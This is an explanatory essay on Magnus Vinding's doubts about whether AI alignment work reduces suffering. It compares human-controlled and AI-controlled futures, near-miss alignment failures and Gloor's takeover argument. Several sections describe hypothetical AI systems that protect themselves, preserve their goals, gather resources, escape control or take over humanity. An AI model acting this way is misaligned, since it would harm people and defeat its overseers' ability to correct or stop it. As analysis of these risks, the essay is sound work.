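# Magnus Vinding on whether AI alignment work reduces suffering

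## Vinding, suffering-focused ethics and the question about alignment

Magnus Vinding is a Danish writer on ethics and a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, a small think tank. He holds a suffering-focused view, which gives foremost priority to reducing suffering, especially severe suffering. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. People who share Vinding's priority disagree about whether this work reduces future suffering.

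Vinding thinks it is very uncertain whether alignment work reduces suffering, and that other work is probably a better way to prevent the worst outcomes. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding (2024) writes that it is unclear whether those outcomes are less likely if people keep control of AI than if they lose it. He does not call alignment work harmful or oppose campaigns to pause AI development, whose supporters want to give safety research time to catch up.

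### Suffering-focused ethics

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views. In *Introduction to Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2024), the philosopher Simon Knutsson and Vinding write that no sharp line separates these views from others, since views can give suffering more or less priority. The strictest versions are forms of negative utilitarianism, in which the only aim is to minimize suffering. Many versions also value other things. Some count happiness as a real good but hold that reducing suffering is generally more important. Others include duties and rights that protect life and autonomy, or value character traits such as patience and consideration for others. Knutsson and Vinding also cite Ohlsson's (1979) principle that it is wrong to benefit people with acceptable lives if someone else must die or suffer unbearably as a result.

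Their own position is near the strict end. They find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake, and they picture empty space as a state in which nothing is missing. However, they say their ethics does not depend on this, and much of their case concerns the victim. A person in unbearable suffering may judge that no benefit could make up for it, and an animal cannot consent to it. By contrast, failing to create a happy life leaves no one worse off.

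An example with invented numbers shows how such views rank possible futures. The first future has no sentient beings, the second has ten billion happy people and a thousand people in constant torture, and the third has ten billion people in constant torture. A view that counts only extreme suffering ranks them in that order, from best to worst. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, would normally rank the second future highest. Suffering-focused views that also value happiness can favor either the first or the second, depending on how much weight they give to suffering. If one tortured life weighs as much as *w* happy lives, the second future has a value of 10 billion − 1,000*w*, so it is better than the empty future as long as *w* is less than ten million. For Knutsson and Vinding, no number of happy lives could outweigh the torture.

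In practice, the gaps between these futures matter more than their ranking. On the strict view, the mostly happy future has a thousand more victims than the empty one, and the very bad future has almost ten billion more than the mostly happy one. Preventing the very bad future is therefore by far the largest gain, and people who think happiness can outweigh suffering would also want to prevent it.

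Critics find the ranking of the empty future hard to accept. Knutsson and Vinding quote Hurka's (2010) objection that negative utilitarianism implies we should choose nothing at all over a world of billions of ecstatic people, one of whom has a brief toothache. A view concerned only with severe suffering avoids this objection, but it still ranks the empty future above the one with a thousand torture victims, and many people will reject it for that reason. But the ranking alone does not determine what anyone should do. Knutsson and Vinding point out that a person can believe both that there are no positive goods and that it is wrong to destroy anything.

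### Risks of astronomical suffering

Much of the suffering-focused work on the long-term future concerns s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all that has existed on Earth. The Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk in Boston, explains the concept in terms of scope (how many individuals an outcome affects) and severity (how bad it is for each of them). A fatal car crash is very bad for its victim but small in scope. The speaker compared the severity of an s-risk to that of factory farming and its scope to the whole universe. Sotala and Gloor's journal article *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) uses a similar definition.

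Such an outcome could occur without cruelty. The talk describes two kinds of accident. People might create large numbers of sentient AI systems that cannot communicate, and make them suffer without noticing. Or a superintelligent AI with an indifferent goal, such as making paperclips, might run sentient simulations because they are useful for that goal. Agents in conflict over resources may also harm each other's interests in ways that cause suffering, even if all of them dislike suffering. The speaker argued from these cases that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction from AI. The argument relies on plausible mechanisms, without a numerical estimate, and on the assumption that artificial systems can suffer.

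Work against s-risks overlaps with work to reduce the risk of human extinction, because some AI safety research serves both aims. But some measures reduce one risk without reducing the other. The Foundational Research Institute gives the example of disaster shelters, which make survival more likely but, to a first approximation, do not change what the survivors' descendants go on to do. Let *p* be the chance that human civilization survives and *r* the chance that a surviving civilization causes astronomical suffering. The risk from this source is then *p* × *r*. If *r* is 1 percent and shelters raise *p* from 80 to 90 percent, the s-risk rises from 0.8 to 0.9 percent. The talk also gives a toy example of the opposite case, in which an AI shuts down by default after 1,000 years. The shutdown would do little against extinction, because the AI could still wipe out humanity before then, but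 it would prevent suffering that lasts longer.

This arithmetic applies less neatly to extinction caused by AI. A pandemic that kills everyone leaves no civilization behind, but an AI that displaces humanity would remain and might create suffering. To know whether preventing such a takeover lowers s-risk, one would have to compare what people and the AI would each do with the future.

An s-risk does not have to look like a catastrophe to everyone. The Foundational Research Institute's text includes the example of a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Some people would regard this as humanity reaching its full potential, even though it would contain suffering on an astronomical scale.

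### Three meanings of a good AI outcome

The word "alignment" can be ambiguous in a similar way. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad distinguish the technical problem of making AI systems act on an intended set of values from the normative problem of deciding which values those should be. They note that the normative problem has received relatively little attention.

For someone who wants to reduce suffering, it helps to distinguish between an AI that does what its users want, an AI with good values, and a future without extreme suffering. If a company tells an AI system to produce chicken meat as cheaply as possible, an obedient system will do so, and the birds will suffer as much as they do now, or more. A system with good values might refuse, and so fail to do what its user wants. But its refusal would not guarantee a future without extreme suffering, because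 the company could use another system, or powerful AI systems with good values could end up in conflict with others that lack them. An AI that ignored every human wish, but whose goals involved no sentient beings, would be a complete failure of alignment, yet it might cause little suffering once it was in power.

In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) apply the distinction to present-day values. They argue that aligning powerful AI with the values and practices of current societies would not be moral alignment and could make existing moral failures permanent.

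Vinding has a more basic doubt about the goal itself. In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Vinding (2018) says alignment is usually pictured as taking a set of human preferences and finding a way to map them onto a machine's goals. Researchers spend most of their effort on the mapping and the machine. He thinks the confusion is about the human preferences, for two reasons.

One reason is that people's values contradict each other. Some philosophers think that the ideal future population is zero, while many classical utilitarians want it to be very large, and no single goal can satisfy both. The other reason is that even one person's brain holds far too little information to specify what that person would want in every future dilemma, so a machine would have to guess. A small amount of new information can also reverse a person's view. Vinding cites his own switch from classical to negative utilitarianism,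 which came after he met a modest number of arguments he had not considered before. He also asks what it would mean to align an AI with our ancestors of ten million years ago on space colonization.

This is a strong argument against aiming for an AI that does exactly what humanity wants. It is weaker against more modest aims, such as an AI that follows instructions within limits or does not try to seize power, because these do not require a complete account of human values. Vinding largely accepts this. He writes that it still makes sense to work on the safety of future machines, and that the best available result is rough rules that reflect a compromise between people who disagree.

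### Vinding's work and the two organizations

Vinding changed his mind about utilitarianism before he did most of his writing on AI. As a classical utilitarian, he thought a universe without sentient life would be tragic. In an essay reprinted in his 2022 collection, *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, he says he held this view because he wanted to be consistent. If death is bad because it means less sentient life, he reasoned, then failing to create a happy person should be just as bad. He now thinks death is bad because it involves suffering and frustrated preferences, which an uncreated person never has.

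Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016) is the background to his later doubts about AI. He writes in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that one of the book's central points is that cognitive ability differs from the general ability to achieve goals, which also depends on technology and culture. Three later books form a series. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) covers moral foundations, *Reasoned Politics* (2022) covers politics and institutions, and *Compassionate Purpose* covers personal development in the service of reducing extreme suffering. The last was new in May 2026, when the Center for Reducing Suffering (2026) held a question session about it. The 2022 collection is not part of the series and contains shorter pieces on theory, replies to critics and practical priorities.

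Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering in 2020 with Tobias Baumann, a researcher on s-risks, according to an entry on the EA Forum (2020), a discussion site for effective altruists. The Center researches how best to reduce the suffering of all sentient beings, and its main priority is preventing s-risks, according to its *About us* page. The Center on Long-Term Risk is older. It was already working on s-risks in 2017, when it was called the Foundational Research Institute, and it studies how to prevent them with a particular focus on AI.

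Vinding's views on alignment are spread over several essays and an interview:

- September 2018: *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of an essay by Lukas Gloor of the Foundational Research Institute.
- December 2018: *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, on conflicting and incomplete human preferences.
- November 2021: an interview on the Utilitarian Podcast, which Docker (2021) introduced in *Magnus Vinding on reducing suffering*, on why AI progress is likely to be gradual and distributed across many systems.
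- September 2022: *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, on why the importance of AI would not make technical safety research the best way to influence it.
- June 2024: *Thoughts on AI pause*, on whether a pause would help and whether human control is the safer outcome.

He has also written shorter pieces on the pace of technological change, including *When Machines Improve Machines*, in which he doubts that AI will cause explosive economic growth.

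Vinding wrote these essays for different occasions, so a reader has to piece together his position from arguments with different targets. One essay addresses a colleague's priorities, another the concept of alignment, and a third a policy proposal. The 2024 essay deals most directly with human control, but it is about a pause and only indirectly about alignment research. Vinding also limits his claims in several places. In the 2022 essay, for instance, he says that technical AI safety and AI governance are worth pursuing, and that his point is only that people should not overlook other ways to influence the same future.

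The pause essay appears to be his latest written statement on AI, and was still the newest post under that topic on his website in July 2026. His more recent essays concern cluelessness, the idea that we have no basis for judging whether an action makes the long-term future better or worse. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, he remains skeptical of this idea but argues that even if it were true, compassion would give people reason to reduce suffering. He and Baumann also answered questions from the public at *Meet CRS*, an online event held by the Center for Reducing Suffering, which has a video recording but no published transcript. The center has since published several posts on AI, including one on whether people who want to reduce suffering should focus on it. Vinding is not named as their author in the center's list of posts, so they are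 not evidence that his own view has changed.

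## Whether human control of AI would mean less suffering

The main long-term effect people expect from alignment work is to make loss of control less likely. Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems, instead of people, decide what civilization does. The alternative is a human-controlled future, in which people make those decisions with the help of advanced AI. To judge whether alignment work reduces suffering, one has to estimate how much suffering each future would contain, and also consider attempts at alignment that almost succeed, because they could turn out worse than either.

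### How an aligned AI could prevent suffering

Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, could cause or prevent astronomical suffering. They consider an AI that becomes a singleton, a single decision-maker that no rival can overrule. It could prevent almost any outcome, so nearly everything would depend on its goals.

An AI whose goals take no account of suffering would still need workers, such as robots or software agents. Pain evolved to guide the behavior of many animals, so it may be the simplest tool for the job. An AI that designed its workers purely for efficiency might therefore make them capable of pain. It might also run sentient simulations, for example to study human psychology or the history of life on Earth. Sotala and Gloor think such an AI could cause vastly more suffering than an advanced human civilization, because the civilization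 would include people who wanted to help the victims and the AI would have no such motive.

Astronomical suffering could also arise without a superintelligence in charge, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent it. Sotala and Gloor use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a world where most minds are computer copies of human brains that work constantly. Nobody knows whether happy minds would be the most productive. If anxious ones were, companies that used them would outcompete the rest, even if every manager disliked the practice. A singleton (a single agent in control of the world) with humane values could forbid it everywhere. Most people's values oppose suffering on this scale, so Sotala and Gloor expect research on aligning AI with human values to lower s-risk as well.

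The comparison depends on whether an AI-controlled future would contain many beings that can suffer. Participants disagreed about this in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate hosted by Tremlett (2025). The philosopher Will MacAskill put the chance of many conscious AIs existing after a takeover at 80 percent or more. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, expected a single AI with no consciousness. If Colbourn is right, a takeover would be a catastrophe for everyone alive, but the future after it might contain little suffering, and a human-controlled future full of sentient beings could contain more.

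### Why extinction differs from AI takeover

An AI that wiped out humanity would still be there afterwards, unlike a deadly pandemic. People often treat human extinction and AI takeover as the same disaster because a hostile or indifferent AI might kill everyone. In Tremlett's debate, MacAskill distinguished human extinction, after which no people or descendants of people remain, from total extinction, after which no intelligent life from Earth remains. An AI that killed humanity and survived would cause only human extinction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, the suffering-focused writer Brian Tomasik expects that a rogue AI would colonize the galaxy.

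Someone can think that alignment work probably reduces suffering and still doubt that other work to reduce extinction risk does. Suppose, for illustration, that the expected amount of future suffering is 10 units under human control, 12 under AI control and zero if no civilization remains. Replacing AI control with human control reduces expected suffering by 2 units. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone increases it by 10, because humanity would survive and might cause suffering on a large scale. These numbers exclude happiness and the suffering of the people who die in the catastrophe, both of which matter on many moral views.

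Most real catastrophes would also be less final than this. The survivors of a nuclear war would probably rebuild, perhaps with more hostile governments and less concern for outsiders, and their descendants might then settle space anyway. Preventing the war could therefore lower s-risk even though it also makes survival more likely. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes another possible benefit of human survival. If wild animals or similar beings suffer on other planets, people who settled space could help them. However, those people could also create far more suffering than they relieved.

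People with different values will disagree about measures that lower one risk and raise another. Sotala and Gloor would rather avoid such conflicts, so they recommend looking for measures without this tradeoff, such as ones that reduce extinction risk and leave s-risk unchanged. But whether alignment helps or harms, and by how much, depends on the gap between 10 and 12 in the example, and Vinding doubts that anyone knows which of those numbers should be larger.

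### Suffering in a human-controlled future

Vinding objects that people discussing an AI pause tend to divide possible futures into doom, in which humanity loses control and dies out, and everything else. He thinks this division is not even roughly accurate, because a future in which people keep control could also contain astronomical suffering.

Vinding gives his reasons briefly, mostly by citing other writers on human moral failings and on competition, which he expects in a wide range of futures, whoever is in charge. Sotala and Gloor give concrete cases, although they are more optimistic about alignment. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, many of them after lives on factory farms. Several past societies treated cruelty as public entertainment. In today's computer games, a player may kill thousands of simulated opponents, and if future games had sentient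 characters, the victims could far outnumber the players. Sotala and Gloor also imagine that the creators of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Some owners would use theirs for torture, even though the AI had done exactly what its creators asked.

A more hopeful reading of the same history is that people are "not evil, just lazy", a phrase that Sotala and Gloor quote from an essay by West. On this reading, factory farming continues because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, and it would end if meat grown from cells became cheaper. DiGiovanni describes a related argument that future people will be willing and able to remove most severe suffering, especially if alignment succeeds. This is an advantage of human control over control by an indifferent AI. But laziness helps the victims only when the humane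 option is also the easy one. If digital workers that suffer were cheaper than ones that do not, the same tendency would increase suffering.

Much also depends on which people are in control. In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Vinding notes that people disagree about whether any good can outweigh extreme suffering, and that both sides have very many supporters. If a plan for a vast digital society would leave one mind in a thousand in agony and make the others happy, a government that thinks the happiness outweighs the agony might approve it, while another would forbid it. An AI that obeyed either of these human governments would be aligned with its users. Under the kind of compromise Vinding considers the best available result, the amount of suffering would depend on how much weight the compromise gave to preventing it.

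Vinding also considers it highly uncertain whether any realistic AI pause would be beneficial overall, on almost all impartial moral views, including ones that do not focus on suffering. A pause might let more companies and governments catch up with the leaders, and the resulting rival AI systems could come into conflict. A worldwide ban enforced by the major powers would largely avoid that problem but would be much harder to achieve. Vinding leaves the detailed argument to others and mainly concludes that advocates of a pause are too confident.

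### What Tomasik's 52 percent means

Vinding shows how unsettled the question is by quoting Tomasik's estimate of a 52 percent probability that human-controlled AGI, an AI with broad human-level abilities, would in expectation result in less suffering than uncontrolled AGI. In his 2014 essay, Tomasik likewise left the comparison as a question for further work, though he described AI safety and policy as a very important area for altruists.

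The 52 percent is a degree of belief about which future contains less suffering, not about how much less. Suppose someone gives 52 percent to a theory on which human control means 100 fewer units of suffering, and 48 percent to a theory on which it means 10 more. On average, human control then prevents about 47 units. If the two amounts are swapped, it adds about 43. A person who is almost undecided about the direction of the effect can therefore have a strong reason to prefer one future.

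Tomasik's estimate is one person's judgment, and Vinding uses it only as an example of the lack of consensus. It supports his case against the view that human control is obviously better, but it cannot show that the two futures are about equally bad.

### Near misses

Alignment work could also increase suffering through a near miss, an AI whose goals are almost what people wanted but contain an error that produces great suffering. DiGiovanni explains why a small error might be worse than a large one. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with an arbitrary goal would be unlikely to seek more of it. But an AI trained to reduce suffering must be able to recognize it and weigh it heavily in its decisions. If a mistake in training reversed that one preference, the AI would use the same abilities to increase suffering.

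DiGiovanni cites a real mistake of this kind. In 2019, OpenAI researchers meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but because of a bug, the model learned to produce as many of them as possible. The case is weak evidence about how likely such a bug would be in a system powerful enough to cause an s-risk, or whether developers would notice it in time to stop it.

A near miss could also happen without a reversed preference. An AI might aim to create as many happy minds as possible but have a false idea of happiness, and so fill the universe with minds that suffer. Sotala and Gloor worry about AI systems that learn human values from a flawed sample. In Victorian London, for example, some people opposed anesthesia in childbirth because they thought it could cause improper sexual dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to values like these might treat suffering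 as a minor matter. Even if alignment succeeds completely, a rival AI could threaten to create suffering to force concessions from an AI that cares about preventing it. The same threat would be useless against an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips.

A small chance of a near miss could cancel the benefit of alignment work, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Expected suffering is again 10 units under human control and 12 under loss of control, and 100 in a near miss. Suppose a research program moves 5 percentage points of probability from loss of control to human control, and 0.2 points from loss of control to a near miss.

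| Change | Probability moved | Change in suffering if it happens | Effect on expected suffering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loss of control becomes human control | 5 points | −2 | −0.100 |
| Loss of control becomes a near miss | 0.2 points | +88 | +0.176 |
| Total | | | +0.076 |

The program does harm overall, even though it is 25 times more likely to bring about human control than a near miss. With these values, it would reduce suffering only if it moved less than about 0.11 points to a near miss. But the result is sensitive to the other numbers. If loss of control meant 20 units of suffering instead of 12, the same program would be clearly beneficial, preventing 0.50 units through human control and adding 0.16 through near misses.

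No one has measured these quantities, so the example doesn't establish whether alignment work is harmful in practice. The effect would also differ between kinds of research. Methods that let people correct an AI after a mistake could make both loss of control and near misses less likely. Sotala and Gloor describe a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to build AI without a complete description of human values. Reversing such an AI's goal would not make it aim to produce what people consider worse than death. This is an example of worst-case AI safety, work aimed at preventing the AI outcomes with the most suffering.

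### Whether both dangers are equally urgent

Vinding strongly agrees with supporters of a pause that preventing horrific AI-controlled outcomes is extremely urgent. He thinks preventing horrific human-controlled outcomes is also extremely urgent, and concludes that the two are roughly equal in urgency. This is a stronger claim than his doubt about which future is worse, because two risks can differ in size even when he is unsure which is larger. His essay on the pause does not compare their scale.

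Vinding argued in his 2018 critique of Gloor's priorities that people with advanced tools would expand into space about as far and as fast as an AI would. This is a good reply to the objection that a superintelligent AI could cause suffering on a much larger scale just because it would be much more powerful than humanity, since people in a human-controlled future would have advanced AI at their service.

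Two civilizations with equal reach could still create different amounts of suffering with the same resources. An indifferent AI would have no reason to use any of them to spare its workers, while people often would. But some people want others to suffer, as punishment or for pleasure, and an indifferent AI would not. DiGiovanni notes that the desire to make wrongdoers suffer has been widespread in history and may last. Human control therefore seems likely to reduce suffering caused by indifference, but it might increase suffering inflicted on purpose. It is an open question which effect would be larger.

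Urgency also depends on how likely each kind of future is. In Tremlett's debate, Colbourn put the chance that a misaligned superintelligence wipes out life on Earth this century at about 90 percent, unless the world enforces a moratorium. Suppose loss of control has a 90 percent chance and human control 10 percent, and each would lead to an equally large s-risk one time in a hundred. The chance of an s-risk under AI control is then 0.9 percent, nine times the chance of one under human control. Someone who expected people to keep control would get the opposite result. How much attention a risk deserves also depends on how much anyone can do about it. Vinding's rough equality could hold, but only if all these factors balance, and he has not shown that they do.

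### Doubts among researchers who give AI more priority

Some researchers linked to the Center on Long-Term Risk share part of Vinding's doubt, although they give AI more priority than he does. In a guide for the Center, DiGiovanni concludes that aligning AI with what people intend is probably neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI.

Alignment may not be sufficient to reduce suffering because people could use an obedient AI to cause it. A malevolent ruler could more easily carry out cruel plans with an AI that reliably followed orders. Well-meaning people might also want to spread sentient life through space without doing much to prevent the suffering that came with it. Alignment may not be necessary either, because some dangerous traits could be avoidable even in an AI that people fail to control. For example, developers might manage to train an AI to have no desire for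 revenge and be less likely to enter destructive conflicts. It could still take power from people, but it would be less likely to cause the worst outcomes. DiGiovanni thinks preventing those traits may be easier than making an AI that never wants to take power.

DiGiovanni still lists alignment as a possible way to reduce s-risk, because it could prevent an indifferent AI from taking over and give people more time to decide how to settle space. But DiGiovanni concludes overall in the guide that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive, meaning beneficial across the range of plausible assumptions. This is close to Vinding's view.

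The effect of one more alignment researcher is harder still to judge. AI companies have their own reasons to make their systems follow instructions, so they would try to align them even if every researcher motivated by altruism stopped. Near misses would remain possible, and might become more likely if the remaining researchers were less careful. An extra researcher could therefore reduce or increase the danger of a near miss, depending on the project. This uncertainty favors choosing projects that target the worst outcomes directly, but it doesn't justify a general withdrawal from alignment work.

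Comparing human control with loss of control also leaves out an important case, in which an AI escapes control but keeps the flawed values it learned from people. Leighton and Veldran, who warn against aligning AI with the flawed values of current societies, list this as a source of suffering separate from people misusing AI and from a misaligned AI escaping control. Such an AI might keep factory farms running long after people had lost the power to close them. Its values would match those of many people today, so better alignment with present values would not prevent the suffering. Leighton and Veldran nevertheless recommend responsible human control of AI, together with a much higher priority for preventing suffering.

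## Whether AI should come first for people who want to reduce suffering

Even if alignment work reduces suffering on balance, people with limited time and money might reduce more of it in some other way. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Lukas Gloor argued that AI deserves priority. Vinding replied to the essay paragraph by paragraph in a 2018 critique. Both want to reduce suffering, but they disagree mostly about the way powerful AI will develop.

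### Gloor's case for AI

Gloor builds his case in steps:

1. AI could surpass human intelligence this century. He puts the chance above 15 percent even on highly conservative assumptions.
2. The change could be fast. Once AI systems can improve their own design, they might go from below human level to far above it in less than a year.
3. A superintelligent AI would be indifferent to people by default. Greater intelligence makes a system better at pursuing its goal but does not change the goal.
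4. It would protect itself, preserve its goal and gather resources, because all of these help with almost any goal.
5. It could gain control over humanity and then settle space, which holds far more resources than Earth.
6. Its goals would then shape the future for millions or even billions of years, so they are the most lasting thing that altruists can influence today.

Gloor illustrates the middle steps with what he calls a silly example, a superintelligent spam filter whose only goal is to minimize unwanted email. The filter might understand that people object to dying, but it would have no reason to care. It would conclude that the safest way to stop spam is to take over the planet and kill anyone who might send it.

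Most of what altruists achieve fades as societies change, although a few institutions, such as the US Constitution, keep their influence for centuries. An AI that protected its goals from change could keep them far longer, and if it settled space, it would also control more matter and energy than any human institution. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from a few rare and very bad outcomes, much as a few very large wars cause most war deaths, so even a fairly unlikely scenario could deserve the most attention.

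He also qualifies his argument. He calls the arguments for a sudden jump in AI abilities speculative and considers a transition over years or decades plausible too, though even twenty years would leave governments little time to prepare. His definition of an AI-shaped future includes futures in which many AI systems interact. He concludes that people should choose projects by their effect on futures that superintelligent AI would rule, not that everyone should do technical alignment work.

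### Vinding's replies

Vinding applies the distinction from *Reflections on Intelligence* to Gloor, who defines intelligence as the general ability to achieve goals but devotes much of his essay to cognitive skill alone. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would drive no faster and the energy supply would be the same. Smarter people could improve the machines, but most machines already reach 15 to 40 percent of the efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can double only a couple of times. A team of superhuman engineers would not have produced the hardware behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, anywhere near twice as fast, because someone would still have had to mine, ship and assemble the materials.

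This is a good reason to doubt that better software alone would transform the economy within months, but a weaker reason to dismiss an AI takeover, because an AI might gain power with existing technology. A commenter on Vinding's later post *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* made this objection, giving the example of an AI that manipulates someone into building a nanotechnology factory.

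Vinding also doubts that any single system could overtake everyone else, and he compares the sudden appearance of one that could to a Bugatti turning up in the Stone Age. One team's spam filter would face the products of rival teams and the rest of the economy, including software built to stop rogue machines. He thinks Gloor's reasoning does not justify putting the probability of an AI takeover above about one in a thousand. But rival systems would protect people only if they acted in people's interests, and having many would help little if they all had the same flaw.

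Vinding answers the concern about indifference by arguing that programmers already spend much of their effort making software do what they intend, and that companies have every reason to continue. All the early versions of AlphaZero, for example, had the goal of winning, and the hard part was making them good at it. He expects the same of later systems, with builders shaping their goals gradually as the systems become more capable. He worries more that future software will do what people want but ignore everyone else, including animals.

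Finally, Vinding thinks people are more likely than a rogue AI to lead the settlement of space, and that human-led settlement could be just as dangerous. For example, a growth race between the United States and China might continue beyond Earth. He adds that a modest improvement across many moderately bad futures could prevent more suffering than a small chance of changing one extreme future. This answers Gloor's point about rare disasters only if the moderately bad futures are likely enough and easy enough to influence, and neither Vinding nor Gloor estimates whether they are.

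### The eight-step multiplication

Near the end of the critique, Vinding quantifies the disagreement. He divides Gloor's case into eight steps and multiplies together the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones are true. The figures for Gloor are Vinding's guesses at what Gloor believes.

| Point of view | Probability of each step | Product |
|---|---|---:|
| Gloor, as Vinding imagines him | Between 0.93 and 0.99 | 0.77 |
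| Vinding | Between 0.01 and 0.4 | 0.00000004 |
| In between | 0.5 for every step | 0.004 |
| Closer to Gloor | 0.75 for every step | 0.1 |

Vinding calls the numbers illustrative and "more or less random", although he says their approximate range reflects where he and Gloor stand on most of the arguments. He doesn't say which claim each number belongs to. He argues that even someone much closer to Gloor's view than to his own would give the whole scenario only about a 10 percent chance, which he thinks is too low for it to dominate other concerns.

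The multiplication is valid, but the method tends to produce low results. Whoever makes the estimate chooses the number of steps, and giving each step a cautious 0.5 yields 0.06 for four steps, 0.004 for eight and 0.000015 for sixteen, even if all three chains describe the same scenario. To avoid this, they have to give a step a higher probability when the earlier steps make it more likely. For instance, if AI has improved itself to far above human level within a year, a single system is also more likely to get far ahead.

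The "in between" row has a related problem. A reader who cannot decide whether Gloor or Vinding understands AI better might give each a 50 percent chance of being right about everything. The probability of the scenario is then half of 0.77 plus half of almost nothing, or about 0.39. This is nearly a hundred times the 0.004 that comes from taking a middle value at every step. The results differ because someone who is wrong about one step is probably wrong about several for the same reason.

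Some of the steps may also be unnecessary. AI could shape the far future without a sudden jump in ability or a single winner, for example if several AI systems gradually took over most decisions, or if a government used obedient AI to make its rule permanent. Each separate route adds to the total probability. If a sudden takeover by one system had a probability of 0.004 and a gradual one by many systems had 0.2, the probability of AI control would be 0.204. Vinding could accept this, because he is arguing against the narrow scenario of a sudden takeover by one system. He accuses Gloor of moving between that scenario and the much broader claim that AI will matter, which he thinks is hardly different from saying that people should try to influence the long-term future.

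Priority also depends on how much suffering is at stake and how much of it extra work could prevent. Suppose Gloor's scenario has a 10 percent chance, human-led settlement of space has a 50 percent chance, and both would involve the same amount of suffering. Work on Gloor's scenario is then better only if the same effort prevents more than five times as large a share of the suffering. If Gloor's scenario has a 0.4 percent chance, the share would have to be more than 125 times as large. Gloor claims that an AI's goals are the most lasting way to influence the future, which is a reason to expect a large difference in how much suffering the work could prevent. The probabilities alone therefore cannot settle the dispute.

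The calculation gives no reason to think that alignment work is harmful, only that preventing a takeover is less valuable if the chance of one is small. Vinding accepts that the scenario may deserve some priority, even significant priority, but denies that it should come before everything else.

### What follows if AI dominates the future

In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* (September 2022), Vinding assumes that AI will dominate the future and argues that people draw conclusions from this too quickly. The AI might be machine-learning software, computer copies of human brains, or people who slowly replace parts of their own brains with implants. It might have about as much power as an elected government has today, or power limited only by physics.

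The premise does not imply that AI will develop quickly. Vinding thinks the change could take many decades or even centuries, and that harmful values could become permanent in a slow transition too. A slow transition might even be better to work on, since people would have more time to learn what helps and would be less likely to cause harm by accident. In *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, he adds that near-term growth rates hardly affect the size of the future. If a civilization will eventually expand at close to the speed of light, growing at 3 percent a year until then instead of as fast as possible delays the expansion by a few thousand years at most. That delay would matter far less than even a slight difference in how the civilization treats sentient beings.

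Fast development would not have to be concentrated in one system either. Vinding agrees with the economist Robin Hanson that growth in AI is more likely to spread across an economy of systems than to come from one. Someone might still focus on a single dominant system because influencing it would have a large effect, but they would have to guess in advance which system will dominate, and a wrong guess could waste the work. Laws and shared values don't require this guess because they can influence many systems at once.

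Vinding concludes from this that neither technical safety research nor AI governance is automatically the best way to influence a future that AI dominates. This argument is better than the multiplication because it doesn't require AI to be unimportant or a takeover to be unlikely. It also brings him closer to Gloor, who leaves open whether to influence AI directly or through broader strategies.

### How his expectations compare with events

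Vinding's doubts about sudden AI growth rest partly on predictions that readers can now check. In 2018, he listed meaningful conversation among the things computers could not do, an example that chatbots have since made obsolete. His claims about hardware matter more. Vinding (2021) wrote in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that growth in software seems "largely determined by growth in hardware", and that hardware progress was slowing. He also wrote that the rapid growth in computing power for the largest AI training runs did not appear to have continued after 2018.

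The remark about training runs was wrong if he meant that growth had stopped. In a 2023 appendix to *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, updated in 2024, he puts the growth of large language models at roughly 750-fold every two years. He claims more cautiously there that the growth rate had been declining since about 2018. He also predicts that AI progress will probably slow within a few years because of rising costs, limits on computer memory and a shortage of good training text.

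So far, AI progress has sped up instead. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. In its original results, the length of tasks that the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update that added much longer tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded that abilities relevant to AI research are still improving quickly but are getting harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several measures, beginning around the release of reasoning models in 2024.

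Vinding also argues that people already use their best machines to build better ones, and that the result has been gradual growth. METR examined a recent case in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, which counts against Vinding's view that growth in software largely follows growth in hardware. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. METR discloses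 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

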